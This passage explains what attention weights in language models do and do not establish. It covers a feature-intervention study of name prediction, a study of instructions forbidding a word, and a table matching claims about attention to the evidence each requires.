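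This last term is close to the claim that attention favours names, but it concerns whether a word is a name, and Kamath and colleagues did not test whether rare names get higher scores than common ones. A researcher could use their method to test this by looking for features that track word frequency and measuring how much they add to each head's score.

Kamath and colleagues tested a similar explanation by intervening on the model. In a prompt about "Aunt Sally", they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only where it affects the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is much better evidence of why the model predicted "Sally" than a large attention weight on the name would be. They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated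 for the changed ones. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

The method explains attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect this competition between positions by hand but do not yet have an automatic way to find it. They also label each head by what it does in one prompt and expect it to do other things in other prompts.

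### What a weight establishes

For a given text, an attention weight shows how much of the value vector at one position went into a head's output at another. If the weight is near zero, the head's output contains almost nothing directly from that position, unless the value vector is unusually long. Information about the word may still have arrived by another route.

An attention weight alone does not show what the model did with the information. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. When the model was very likely to say the word without the instruction, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed to avoid it and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both outcomes. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so individual heads may have behaved differently.

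Some researchers still offer attention weights as explanations but add a test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) weights the sentences of a legal case and checks how predictions change when the most attended ones are removed. This can show that those sentences matter. Comparing the results with those from deleting random sentences of similar length would show whether attention identifies influential sentences better than chance.

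For a head that gives a large weight to the rare name "Antwerp", each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The head drew mainly on the position of "Antwerp" | the attention weight |
| That position contributed a lot to the head's output | the weight and the vector it multiplies |
| The model's answer depended on this contribution | a change in the answer when the researcher removes it |
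| The answer depended on the name itself | a change in the answer when another name replaces it |
| The head attended to the name because it is rare | a consistent fall in the weight when common names replace rare ones that are otherwise similar |

The last claim is about what causes the attention, and the two before it are about its effect, so either kind can be true without the other. A head might attend to "Antwerp" because the word is rare without affecting the answer, or the answer might depend on "Antwerp" for reasons unrelated to its frequency.
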